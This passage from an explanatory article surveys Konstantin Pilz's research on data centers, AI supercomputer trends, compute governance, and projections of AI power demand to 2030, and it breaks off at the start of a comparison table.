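# Konstantin Pilz on AI supercomputers and governing AI through computing power

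## Pilz's work, the data center industry and why compute can be governed

Konstantin Pilz is a researcher who studies where the computing power behind artificial intelligence is located, who owns it, what it costs, how much electricity it needs, and whether governments can use it to oversee AI. Researchers in this field call computing power "compute", and they use "compute governance" to mean overseeing or steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting access to compute. Pilz's main publications are a survey of the data center industry (2023), a dataset of AI supercomputers (2025), projections of the power that AI data centers will need (2025), and a model of how AI capabilities spread as training gets cheaper (2023, with a conference version in 2025). He wrote nearly all of this with others, most often with Lennart Heim. According to Just Security's undated profile *Lennart Heim*, Heim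 led the compute research at a center within RAND, a large American policy research organization.

Pilz earned a bachelor's degree in biology at Leipzig University. He then worked on the governance of AI hardware as a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and later joined the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as a graduate research assistant, according to CSET's profile *Konstantin Pilz*. He also studied for a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. Just Security's undated profile, *Konstantin F. Pilz*, lists him as a research assistant at RAND. In June 2025 RAND published *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on China's industrial policy for AI that Pilz wrote with four co-authors. In September 2025 Negele and Shamir (2025), of RAND Europe, referred Germany's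 digital ministry to the supercomputer dataset and power projections he had worked on, as background for a national data center strategy.

### Compute and how to measure it

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in steps per second. An American executive order of October 2023 used both measures, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per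 second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because clusters rarely run at full speed.

Training builds a model by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model for users. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular service produces billions of answers, so most AI compute went to inference even in 2024. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 90% for Amazon's cloud business and, measured by machine learning's energy use, 60% for Google.

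Operators rarely publish the speed of their machines, so *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) relies on power capacity, the most electricity a site can draw at once, measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt supplies roughly a thousand American households. An NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20 MW site, typical for new construction in 2023, could run about 16,000 of these chips. The conversion is crude because it ignores the share of power that goes to cooling, and because each generation of chips does more work per watt than the last.

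### The data center industry in 2023

*Compute at Scale* is a survey that Pilz spent about 400 hours on, with Heim as his mentor. He read public data and market reports, spoke to industry experts, attended an industry conference in March 2023, and drew on an unfinished study by the consultant William Hodkins.

Much of the survey explains what a data center is. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, transformers step it down, and a central distributor feeds it to the rest of the building. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first minutes until diesel generators start. About 70–90% of the power reaches the servers, which stand in racks and hold the chips, memory and storage. The rest is overhead. Its standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, which is ideally 1.0.

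Most of the overhead goes to cooling. Air or liquid carries heat away from the racks, and the site then removes it using cold outside air, evaporating water, or chillers that work like refrigerators. Evaporation saves electricity but uses about 1,800 to 2,900 liters of water per megawatt per hour. Fast links inside the building let thousands of chips work on one job, and an expert told Pilz that in AI clusters this networking equipment can cost almost as much as the computing hardware. Fences, cameras, guards and biometric scanners protect the site.

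The owner of the building, the owner of the hardware and the user of the hardware may be three different parties. In an "enterprise" data center, a company puts its own servers in its own building. Pilz and Heim tentatively estimate that these sites hold 50–70% of all hardware. The rest is in "colocation" sites, where a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. A cloud provider can operate from either kind of site, renting out its machines over the internet to customers who usually do not know where the machines are. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the cloud market. The separation between these parties matters for regulation because a landlord may know how much power a tenant draws but not who is training what. Pilz thought large AI clusters were mostly in enterprise data centers, but he described this as only an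 impression.

Building and equipping a data center costs $5–15 million per megawatt before any computers go in. Pilz and Heim estimate that filling one megawatt with H100 servers would cost about $32 million more at 2023 list prices, so the servers in an AI data center cost two to six times as much as the rest of the facility.

The survey's most cited number is its rough estimate of 500 sites worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. Pilz and Heim started with the 84 main sites that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft report, and assumed that at least 80% of them exceed 100 MW, which gives 67. They assumed that China had half as many again, bringing the total to about 100, and added an allowance for other companies to reach 140. As a check, they assumed that sites of this size use at most half of the industry's electricity, and found that there could hardly be more than 225. They scaled up from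 this result to estimate about 400 sites between 10 and 100 MW, and one industry expert agreed with the order of magnitude. Their 70% confidence range for all sites above 10 MW is 335 to 1,325.

A fourfold range is reasonable for this method. The method works well for describing how the industry operates, what its parts cost and who plays which role, because many independent sources agree on those things. Its totals are much less reliable. Colocation companies advertise their sites, but owners of enterprise data centers, where Pilz expected to find most of the AI chips, say little about theirs. Chinese sites are largely missing from the public record, and experts warned him that market data is often unreliable. No survey of this kind can show how many AI chips each company holds. The later supercomputer dataset, which records individual machines, is meant to narrow that gap.

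Several of the figures are also out of date. Pilz and Heim valued the data center industry at about $250 billion, based on market reports that ranged from $206 billion to $321 billion and left out chip production. They also cited analysts' forecasts that the AI infrastructure market would grow from some $30 billion to more than $100 billion within five years. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026 alone, and the world will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. Yearly construction spending can't be compared directly with market size to calculate a growth rate, but the AI forecasts were clearly far too low.

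The industry's electricity use has changed less than the money involved. Pilz and Heim estimate that the industry draws about 45 gigawatts (GW), or 1–2% of world electricity. The Wikipedia article *Data center* gives 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, about 1.5% of world demand, or an average of 47 GW. Pilz and Heim's older figure includes roughly 15 GW of cryptocurrency mining, so the two figures may not cover the same machines.

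In 2023, Pilz and Heim thought sites of 10–100 MW were most likely to host AI clusters. The largest single training runs now draw more than 100 MW, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By the 2023 count, only about 140 sites in the world were large enough for such a run.

Pilz and Heim also judged that world data center capacity could hardly grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI rose sharply, because grids lack spare power and construction needs many specialized parts that take a long time to get. They expected chip supply to limit growth even sooner. They describe this part of the survey as considerably more speculative than the rest, and they did not use a formal model to reach the 40% figure.

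### Why compute can be governed

If advanced AI needs large, expensive, power-hungry buildings, a government can in principle find them and set conditions on their use. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, develop this idea at length in a paper. Pilz is one of the nineteen but not one of the eight primary authors, and the group states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so the paper is better evidence of the school of thought he works in than of his own views.

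Their case begins with the importance of compute. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute, and the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Companies kept buying because the results were dependable. According to scaling laws, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. These laws predict particular skills less reliably, and such skills can appear suddenly. For a regulator, training compute is therefore a better guide to a model's general strength than to any specific danger.

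The other half of the case is practical, and it depends on four properties of AI hardware.

Sastry and colleagues call the first of these detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon had announced when they wrote, needs more than 25 MW before cooling, and such a site requires permits, grid connections and a building that is visible in satellite images. To show that there are few sites of the largest size, they cite the estimate of 140 from *Compute at Scale*, so the uncertainty of that estimate also affects their argument. They concede that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

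They also note that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites, and the industry has since moved in that direction. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, present distributed training as an opportunity for Europe and advise the European AI Office to monitor the trend. If an owner divides 100,000 chips among a few sites, the sites can still be detected, since each may draw tens of megawatts, but it is harder to work out which ones belong together. This is a problem for rules like the one in the 2023 executive order, which required reporting of clusters only when the machines were in a single data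 center.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's job is also unavailable to the next. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once someone publishes them. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

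Hardware is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces the large majority of them, and a handful of firms dominate chip design and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits. A rule that binds those firms affects almost every buyer. Chips are also easier to count and withhold because they come from a few factories.

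### What governments could do with it, and what could go wrong

Sastry and colleagues see three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They could gain visibility into AI development, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could reallocate compute to subsidize academic or public-interest research, shift capacity between countries, or alter the overall pace of progress. They could also enforce rules through compute, such as by limiting how many chips can be networked together or by having chips built so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties.

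Some of these proposals were much further along than others. When the paper appeared in February 2024, the United States already had reporting rules and had barred sales of the most relevant chips to China since October 2022, and several governments were funding public AI computing. Several of the enforcement ideas still needed basic research. The paper's authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

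Critics of the export controls told Washington that cutting China off would hurt American firms and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, eventually depriving the United States of its leverage. Defenders answered that China had been pursuing independence long before 2022. The dispute matters beyond this policy, since the supply chain is concentrated partly because buyers have had little reason to build an alternative.

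Sastry and colleagues name risks of governing compute such as intrusion into private computing, leaks of commercially or strategically valuable information, and the concentration of power in whoever controls access. A register of the world's AI chips would be a target for spies. Licenses for large training runs could protect the companies that can already afford such runs. To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, developing monitoring methods that preserve privacy, reserving compute controls for dangers that justify acting in advance, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology, and building in procedural safeguards.

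Exempting small-scale computing protects ordinary users, but it also means compute governance can miss some narrow models that may be dangerous without needing much compute. The 2023 executive order addressed this with a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was set at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, and one existing model already appeared to exceed it. Better algorithms and chips create a similar problem for general models by letting developers reach a given capability with less compute or less money, which Pilz's model of cheaper training addresses. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction covers more developers and more ordinary computing, which brings back the privacy problems the exemption was meant to avoid. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale dangers will probably need tools other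 than compute governance.

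## The dataset of 500 AI supercomputers: growth, cost and ownership

A regulator that sets a compute threshold has to know how large the largest AI supercomputers are, how fast they are growing and who owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the machines themselves, whereas Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey counted only buildings. Pilz wrote the paper with Heim and with James Sanders and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI.

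No public list was adequate for studying AI supercomputers. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on owners to submit their machines, and cloud companies gain little by interrupting paid work to run the qualifying test. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. The test also measures AI performance poorly. It uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use less precise 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on the test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Some market research firms track AI machines more closely, but they sell their data and rarely disclose their methods.

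### How the authors built the dataset

The dataset counts a system of AI chips on one campus as an AI supercomputer if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. This threshold rises as the leading systems improve. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents (the performance of 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips) until August 2024, and was 2,000 in March 2025.

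The campus rule is a compromise. Counting only chips in a single building would split some machines in two, and counting any group of chips able to train a model together would require details of network links that owners almost never publish. Under the campus rule, the dataset counts sites separately even when they share a training run. It also includes some machines whose internal networks are too slow for large training runs. Pilz and colleagues accept these machines because an owner can replace the network for about 10–20% of the machine's cost.

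The team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages they found, which gave about 2,500 candidates. They checked these by hand and added machines from the Top500, Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and other lists. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong. The team keeps the method for that search private because some Chinese websites vanished or began serving malware after public reports cited them. For the same reason, the public version of the data, Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, omits the names of Chinese machines and rounds their specifications to one significant figure.

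The search produced 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, which left 501 from 2019 onward (the "500" of the paper's abstract) and 225 older ones. They then dropped 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single machines, 15 that they were not confident existed as described, and 113 that were only planned. They used the remaining 470 to work out how performance is divided among owners and countries. They calculated growth rates from only the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they began operating. For most machines, they used the date of the first public report as the starting date, which they expect to be a few weeks or months late.

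### How fast the leading machines grew

The leading machines became about 2.5 times as fast each year, doubling in speed every nine months. Half of this growth came from using more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from using better ones (1.6 times as fast each year). Their chips improved faster than AI chips in general, which became only about 1.4 times as fast each year at 16 bits, because the owners of leading machines buy the newest models. The fastest machine in the Top500 became 1.45 times as fast each year between 1994 and 2023.

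Power needs grew by a factor of 2.0 each year and hardware costs by a factor of 1.9. Both rose more slowly than performance because performance per watt improved 1.34 times a year and performance per dollar 1.36 times. Almost all the gain in energy efficiency came from new chips. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year because power usage effectiveness (PUE) in AI data centers was already close to its minimum of 1.0.

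The growth in AI supercomputers is easiest to see by comparing Summit, the world's leading machine at the start of 2019, with Colossus, which led in March 2025. Summit was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus in Memphis.

| Measure | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio | Yearly growth from Summit to Colossus | Yearly growth fitted to the 57 machines |
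|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 57 | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 | 1.8× | 1.9× |
| Speed per watt | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 | 1.2× | 1.34× |

The last two columns differ because the 57 machines do not include Summit, which began operating before 2019, when the regression starts. The machines that entered the top ten over the next two years were smaller, so the fitted line starts from a low base. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that several machines from 2017 and 2018 are well above their trend, and that including older systems would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers. They left those systems out because they have little data from before 2019, and they note that the largest early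 machines served many branches of science and may not be comparable with machines for training AI. That is a fair reason to prefer 2.5 for measuring how quickly companies scaled up AI training, although the world record grew by only about 1.9 times a year.

Progress was also uneven. The leading machine's speed rose by about 70% in total between June 2022 and June 2024, and then Colossus arrived, eight times as fast as the previous leader.

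The growth in supercomputer speed is consistent with earlier work at Epoch AI, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. The speed of company-owned machines, measured at the fastest number format each one supports, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and the length of the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.4, which together give the same 4.2. Throughout the period, the biggest company machines were roughly ten times as fast as the biggest known training runs required, so developers had room for experiments and larger runs.

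Newer data show no slowdown. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This figure covers sales across the whole industry, not the size of single machines, so its match with the supercomputer growth rate is partly a coincidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. That is somewhat faster than the trend Pilz and colleagues measured.

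### Where the power and cost figures come from

Owners reported the power needs of only 15% of the machines. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiply four numbers: the chips in the machine, the rated power of each chip, an overhead factor of 2.03 for processors, storage and network equipment, and the typical PUE of an AI data center in that year. Colossus had 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts, and the PUE for 2025 was 1.10:

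200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

Each 700-watt chip therefore requires almost 1.6 kilowatts at the site's grid connection at peak, though average use is usually well below that. The estimates closely match the power figures that owners reported, with a correlation of 0.97. But a correlation can't reveal an error that scales every estimate by the same factor, and the authors apply the overhead of one NVIDIA server to every type of chip. The power estimates are still more reliable than the cost estimates, because chip makers publish the rated power of most chips, while the prices large buyers pay are private.

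When a supercomputer's owner has not reported its cost, Pilz and his coauthors estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the latest known price per chip. They then multiply by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers negotiate. The resulting estimate is about 1.71 times the undiscounted price of the chips and excludes the building, electricity and maintenance.

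Pilz and colleagues are 90% confident that the true cost of a machine is within a factor of about three of their estimate. For Colossus, the range is about $2 billion to $22 billion. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual prices, because an error that inflates every estimate equally doesn't affect it. But some errors don't affect every estimate equally. Most reported costs are for public machines, which were prominent in the early years, and national laboratories got unusually good deals. Oak Ridge, for example, reportedly paid close to half price for Summit's chips. Some of the measured growth in cost may therefore reflect a change in who was buying.

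### Companies overtake governments

In 2019 companies owned about 40% of the computing performance in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By 2025 the company share had risen to about 80% and the public share had fallen to about 15%. The rest was in joint projects, which include private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The leading company machines also grew faster, at 2.7 times a year compared with 1.9 for public ones. If the two groups were growing at the same rate, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public machine in March 2025. It cost about $600 million and had 22% of the speed of Colossus.

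Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to the commercial value of AI. The leading machines of 2019 belonged to the US Department of Energy and were used for research in many fields. Products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot then showed that large models could earn money. Companies used investment to build bigger machines and train better models, which attracted more users and investment. Companies also build dozens of machines because they have millions of users to serve, whereas a government usually builds a few for research. The dataset alone can't prove this explanation, but the timing is consistent with it, as is the slower growth of machines that depended on public budgets.

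Pilz and his co-authors see two problems with the shift to company ownership. University researchers can rent time on company machines, but most can't afford more than a few thousand chips, even briefly. Governments also know less about the computing power in their own countries, so the paper suggests that companies report it.

### The United States and China

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be prominent in supercomputing, had small shares.

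The size of the American lead depends on the unit. In 16-bit operations per second, machines in the United States added up to 9.1 × 10²⁰ and those in China to 1.9 × 10²⁰, a lead of nearly five to one. In H100-equivalents the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, nearly eight to one. (The paper's own text gives "almost 9 times", which matches neither pair.)

The two ratios differ because of how Pilz and colleagues define an H100-equivalent. They take each chip's speed at the lowest-precision number format it supports and divide it by the H100's speed at 8 bits, which is twice its speed at 16 bits. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, they divide its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so the chip counts for half of what it would in a 16-bit comparison. Many of the Chinese machines probably run on such chips. The wider ratio is the better guide if developers train at 8 bits, but Pilz and colleagues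 could not establish when that became common. Chinese announcements often leave out the number format, so even the 16-bit total for China is approximate.

Pilz and his co-authors argue that the United States leads because companies took over from governments and most of the relevant companies are American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated the cloud market in 2019, and American companies trained 18 of the 25 largest AI models on record. The United States also dominates chip design, and its export controls have left Chinese companies relying on weaker American chips or domestic ones. Pilz and his co-authors expected the American lead to last at least another six years.

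### Do the shares survive the gaps in the data?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer performance, and coverage varies widely by company. Meta reportedly owned 350,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and the dataset accounts for 43% of them. It accounts for about 5% of Google's H100s, fewer than 4% of Google's own TPU chips, and none of Apple's H100s. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had an estimated 310,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, and the dataset accounts for 3% of them. It accounts for none of the 230,000 that analysts attribute to Tencent, another Chinese technology company.

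The reasons are mostly commercial. NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicize successful projects, but Google gains little by announcing how it uses its own chips. Chinese companies have reason to avoid American regulators' attention, especially if they hold smuggled chips.

Pilz and his coauthors argue that the dataset's proportions are roughly right because its coverage is low everywhere. It includes about 9–13% of the AI chips that manufacturers had produced, according to public estimates. For China, they used estimates of the country's total 16-bit performance from the market research firm IDC. The dataset included between 10% and 20% of that total in every year from 2020 to 2024, which is close to its coverage of the world. China's large companies appear almost absent from the chip counts partly because many Chinese entries record a machine's speed without naming its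 chips. Pilz and his coauthors also looked for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half, and for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese runs.

This defense works only if coverage of China and of other countries is similar, and a range of 10–20% allows one to be twice the other. If the dataset covered 10% of Chinese performance and 20% of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 26% and America's 65%. With the rates reversed, China would have 8% and the United States 81%. The United States leads in either case, but China's 15% could be off by almost a factor of two. The IDC comparison puts coverage of China at 20% for the end of 2024, the top of the range, which suggests that the dataset may have overstated China's share.

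The growth of the company share is the most reliable of these results. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the machines missing from the dataset mostly belong to companies, and the true company share in 2025 was probably higher than 80%.

The evidence that China's share rose to 40% of the total at the start of 2022 is much weaker, and Pilz and colleagues doubt the apparent rise. One machine, Sunway OceanLight, accounted for nearly a third of the Chinese computing performance they had recorded by the end of 2021, and they were unsure whether its processors should count as AI chips. They also declined to rank individual companies.

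### Newer counts of owners and countries

Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that tracks large data centers by satellite. It now estimates ownership from chip sales, which include chips that no company has announced. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These estimates don't separate out governments, so they can't directly confirm the 80%, but the five companies' share alone comes close to it.

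Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), on which Pilz gave feedback, ranks Google first among owners of AI computing power, with about a quarter of the world total. Most of that is TPUs. Pilz and colleagues' dataset had missed nearly all TPUs, so they were right not to use it to rank companies.

The newest figures on countries' shares come from customs records. Since 2022, about 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the performance, because it relies on weaker chips. The 2025 estimate for the United States is therefore close to the newer figures. The estimate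 for China now looks too high, although part of the difference may be a real decline in its share.

Federal Reserve staff (2026) expected the opposite error, treating the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden. That is correct for the amount of compute in China, but not necessarily for China's share, since the dataset missed most American machines too.

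China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what is counted. Chinese companies own just over 5% if smuggled chips are left out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world total and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes Western cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. It compares an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips with one of 2.8 million from the workloads that Chinese AI companies run. The second estimate's author admits that it involves a good deal of guesswork and that both could be wrong.

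Renting matters just as much in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to know what either developer could train would have to ask about its cloud contracts, because ownership records would show little of the compute it uses.

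## Projections of chips, cost and power to 2030

In 2025, Pilz published two forecasts for 2030. One, from the dataset, covers the largest single AI supercomputer. The other, from a report he co-wrote at RAND, covers all AI data centers worldwide. Both are extrapolations from past growth rates. They are useful for identifying which resource would run short first if growth continued at the same pace, but they can't show whether it will.

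### The largest AI supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues projected chips, cost and power to 2030 by starting with the figures for Colossus and applying the yearly growth rates they had measured for the period since 2019. They describe the method as simplistic and round the results heavily.

| Measure | Colossus, March 2025 | Yearly growth | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
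| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $7 billion | 1.9× | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0× | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5× | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² |

The power figure is sensitive to small changes in the growth rate. The period from March 2025 to June 2030 is 5.25 years, so:

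300 MW × 1.9^5.25 ≈ 8.7 GW

300 MW × 2.0^5.25 ≈ 11.4 GW

Pilz and his co-authors report that power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, but also that it doubled every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year. Their 90% confidence interval for the annual growth factor is 1.6 to 2.2, which would result in 3.5 GW to 19 GW in 2030. This range reflects only the uncertainty about past growth.

The projection also depends on the starting machine. The leading system in June 2024, nine months earlier, belonged to Meta and needed 40 MW. Doubling that every year gives only 2.6 GW by June 2030.

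Pilz and colleagues thought the chips for such a machine were attainable. If annual production of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year, manufacturers will make between 7 million and 144 million chips in 2030, and the largest machine will need between 1% and 27% of them. The money also looked attainable. Building a 9 GW site would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion hardware cost, but Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and OpenAI's Stargate project aimed for up to $500 billion over four years.

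Pilz and his co-authors concluded that power would probably be the main constraint. They thought a 2 GW machine was likely feasible by 2028, but expected a 9 GW one to run into trouble with permits, equipment supply and perhaps local opposition. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site used even several gigawatts. They expected companies to respond by spreading training runs over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A company's total compute would then be a better measure of what it could train than the size of its largest machine.

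The trends also cannot all continue together. If training runs keep getting longer at the same rate, the largest will last 16 months by 2030. A run that long makes little sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. If runs stop getting longer, supercomputers must grow faster than before for training compute to stay on trend.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that the power industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, takes this into account. It covers the power needed for one training run. Training compute grows by 4.2 times a year, but more efficient chips and longer runs each reduce the power required. With the middle values for both, the calculation is:

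4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

The power used by the largest training run is projected to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. It would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. EPRI did not model limits on power supply, and it considers the upper part of that range less likely to be achievable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same 4–16 GW range.

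Pilz's forecast of 9 GW falls near the middle of that range, but the agreement is weak support because Epoch AI staff worked on both forecasts and EPRI cites the supercomputer dataset as corroboration. The forecasts also measure different things, since a training run may use only part of a site.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

The forecast for June 2026 was too low. In May 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's records was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It had 1.1 GW of capacity and had cost $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That is almost twice the forecast power and two and a half times the forecast cost.

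Much of the extra cost may arise because Pilz and his co-authors left the cost of the building out of their forecast. Adding it at their rate of $10 billion per gigawatt raises the forecast to $20 billion, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. If Epoch AI's figure includes the buildings, New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. In that case, the forecast was about right on cost per gigawatt but underestimated how much capacity companies would build in one place.

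The number of chips is harder to compare, because newer chips draw more power each. According to EPRI, the plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was 400,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips and 1.2 GW of power. At that ratio, 300,000 chips would need 900 MW, 50% more than the forecast.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling, by November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene had 824 MW. An undated list from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW. In both lists the largest site exceeds 1 GW, a level Pilz's extrapolation didn't reach until June 2027.

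The comparison slightly favors the newer sites because Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly 10 km of each other as one data center, even if no network joins them, while Pilz's dataset required a single campus. But this difference probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly two to one. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.5 times a year in the forecast.

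The largest site would now have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8 a year to reach 9 GW by June 2030. That makes the forecast easier to meet than it looked in 2025, but a little over a year of fast growth is weak evidence that anyone can find several gigawatts for one location. Companies are also spreading capacity across sites, as Pilz and his co-authors expected. Stargate's seven sites have a combined planned capacity of more than 9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, enough to power the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Pilz's forecast was for a single machine with the same power and computing performance.

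### Total demand from AI data centers

In January 2025, Pilz and his co-authors published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* at RAND. It estimates that all AI data centers together, for both training and running models, could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, according to a RAND newsletter. All the world's data centers had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022, according to the findings reproduced in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The same findings include a forecast that a single training site could need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

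The forecast of the total is based on the supply of AI chips. EPRI reports that the RAND team estimated existing AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and used a growth rate of 70% a year. That rate is the middle case from an Epoch AI study of how fast manufacturers could expand chip production, which gave a range of 30% to 100%.

Applying 70% annual growth to the capacity added each year closely reproduces the published totals. Starting from 10.7 GW, additions of 10 GW in 2025, 17 GW in 2026 and 29 GW in 2027 give 67 GW by the end of 2027. Three more years give 341 GW at the end of 2030. The RAND team's exact steps may differ. In this reconstruction, the 2030 total depends heavily on the growth rate, ranging from about 140 GW at 30% a year to about 640 GW at 100%.

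Other forecasts of AI capacity in 2030 are much lower. The lowest figure in the table comes from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which adds up publicly disclosed plans for AI sites.

| Source | Assumption | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
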